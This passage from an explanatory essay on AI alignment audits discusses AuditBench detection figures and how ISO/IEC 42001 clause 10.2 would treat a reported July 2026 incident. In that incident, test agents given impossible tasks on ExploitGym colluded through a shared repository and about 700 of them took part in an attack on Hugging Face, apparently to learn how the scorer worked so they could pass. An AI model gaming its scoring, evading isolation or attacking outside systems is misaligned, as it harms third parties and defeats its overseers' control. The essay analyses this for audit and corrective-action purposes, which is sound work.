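More than three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and a clean result would only reduce the chance of an unwanted goal from 5% to 2.4%. The 58% detection rate is the best result from *AuditBench*, but the 5% starting chance and the false-alarm rate are assumptions. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate for clean models.

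The objection is convincing against a certificate that declares an agent free of unwanted goals, but weaker against using an alignment audit as evidence, because the auditor can base the finding on whether a specific requirement was met. If the retailer's procedure requires it to investigate every alarm within 30 days, the auditor can check whether it did. If R.1 requires the agent to correctly handle 40 out of 50 tickets with unwelcome answers and it handled 31, it failed, whatever goal explains the failures. Such findings also don't depend on whether models have goals at all, which researchers still dispute.

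### The July 2026 incident and clause 10.2

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files through a shared software repository. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

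*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is METR's account of the incident. Many of the agents had unintentionally impossible tasks and looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the required data, but expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained it. The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented the check.

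This judgement is better supported than a guess from the outcome alone, because the investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. But they worked at OpenAI for only six days and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so Wijk and colleagues offer an explanation of what the agents were trying to achieve, but not of how training produced that tendency.

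Suppose a different developer, whose ISO/IEC 42001 management system covered its evaluations, had a similar incident. The break-in wouldn't automatically be a nonconformity under clause 10.2, since the standard's requirements apply to the organization, not to AI agents. The developer would have to identify a requirement it had failed to meet. If its procedures required isolation between agents, the shared repository would be a clear nonconformity. Without such a requirement, the case would be harder to classify, though the milder duty in clause 8.1 to consider corrective action could still apply.

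After identifying a nonconformity, the developer would have to look for its causes. It could correctly name the shared repository and the impossible tasks as causes, then close the repository and remove the tasks. Both changes would make a repeat less likely, but neither would explain why so many agents prioritized a passing score over staying within their assigned task.

Clause 10.2 doesn't specify how far back the search for causes must go. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the root causes. A developer could use the same questions under clause 10.2. The clause requires corrective action to be appropriate to the effects of a nonconformity,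 and an attack on another company is serious enough to justify examining the training reward as well as the repository.

The certification auditor might not take the search that far. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit team is expected to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant parts of the management system. For this developer, that could mean finding a missing isolation rule or a risk assessment that left out cooperation between agents. Tracing the incident back to a reward or a learned goal would require examining the training runs and the resulting models.
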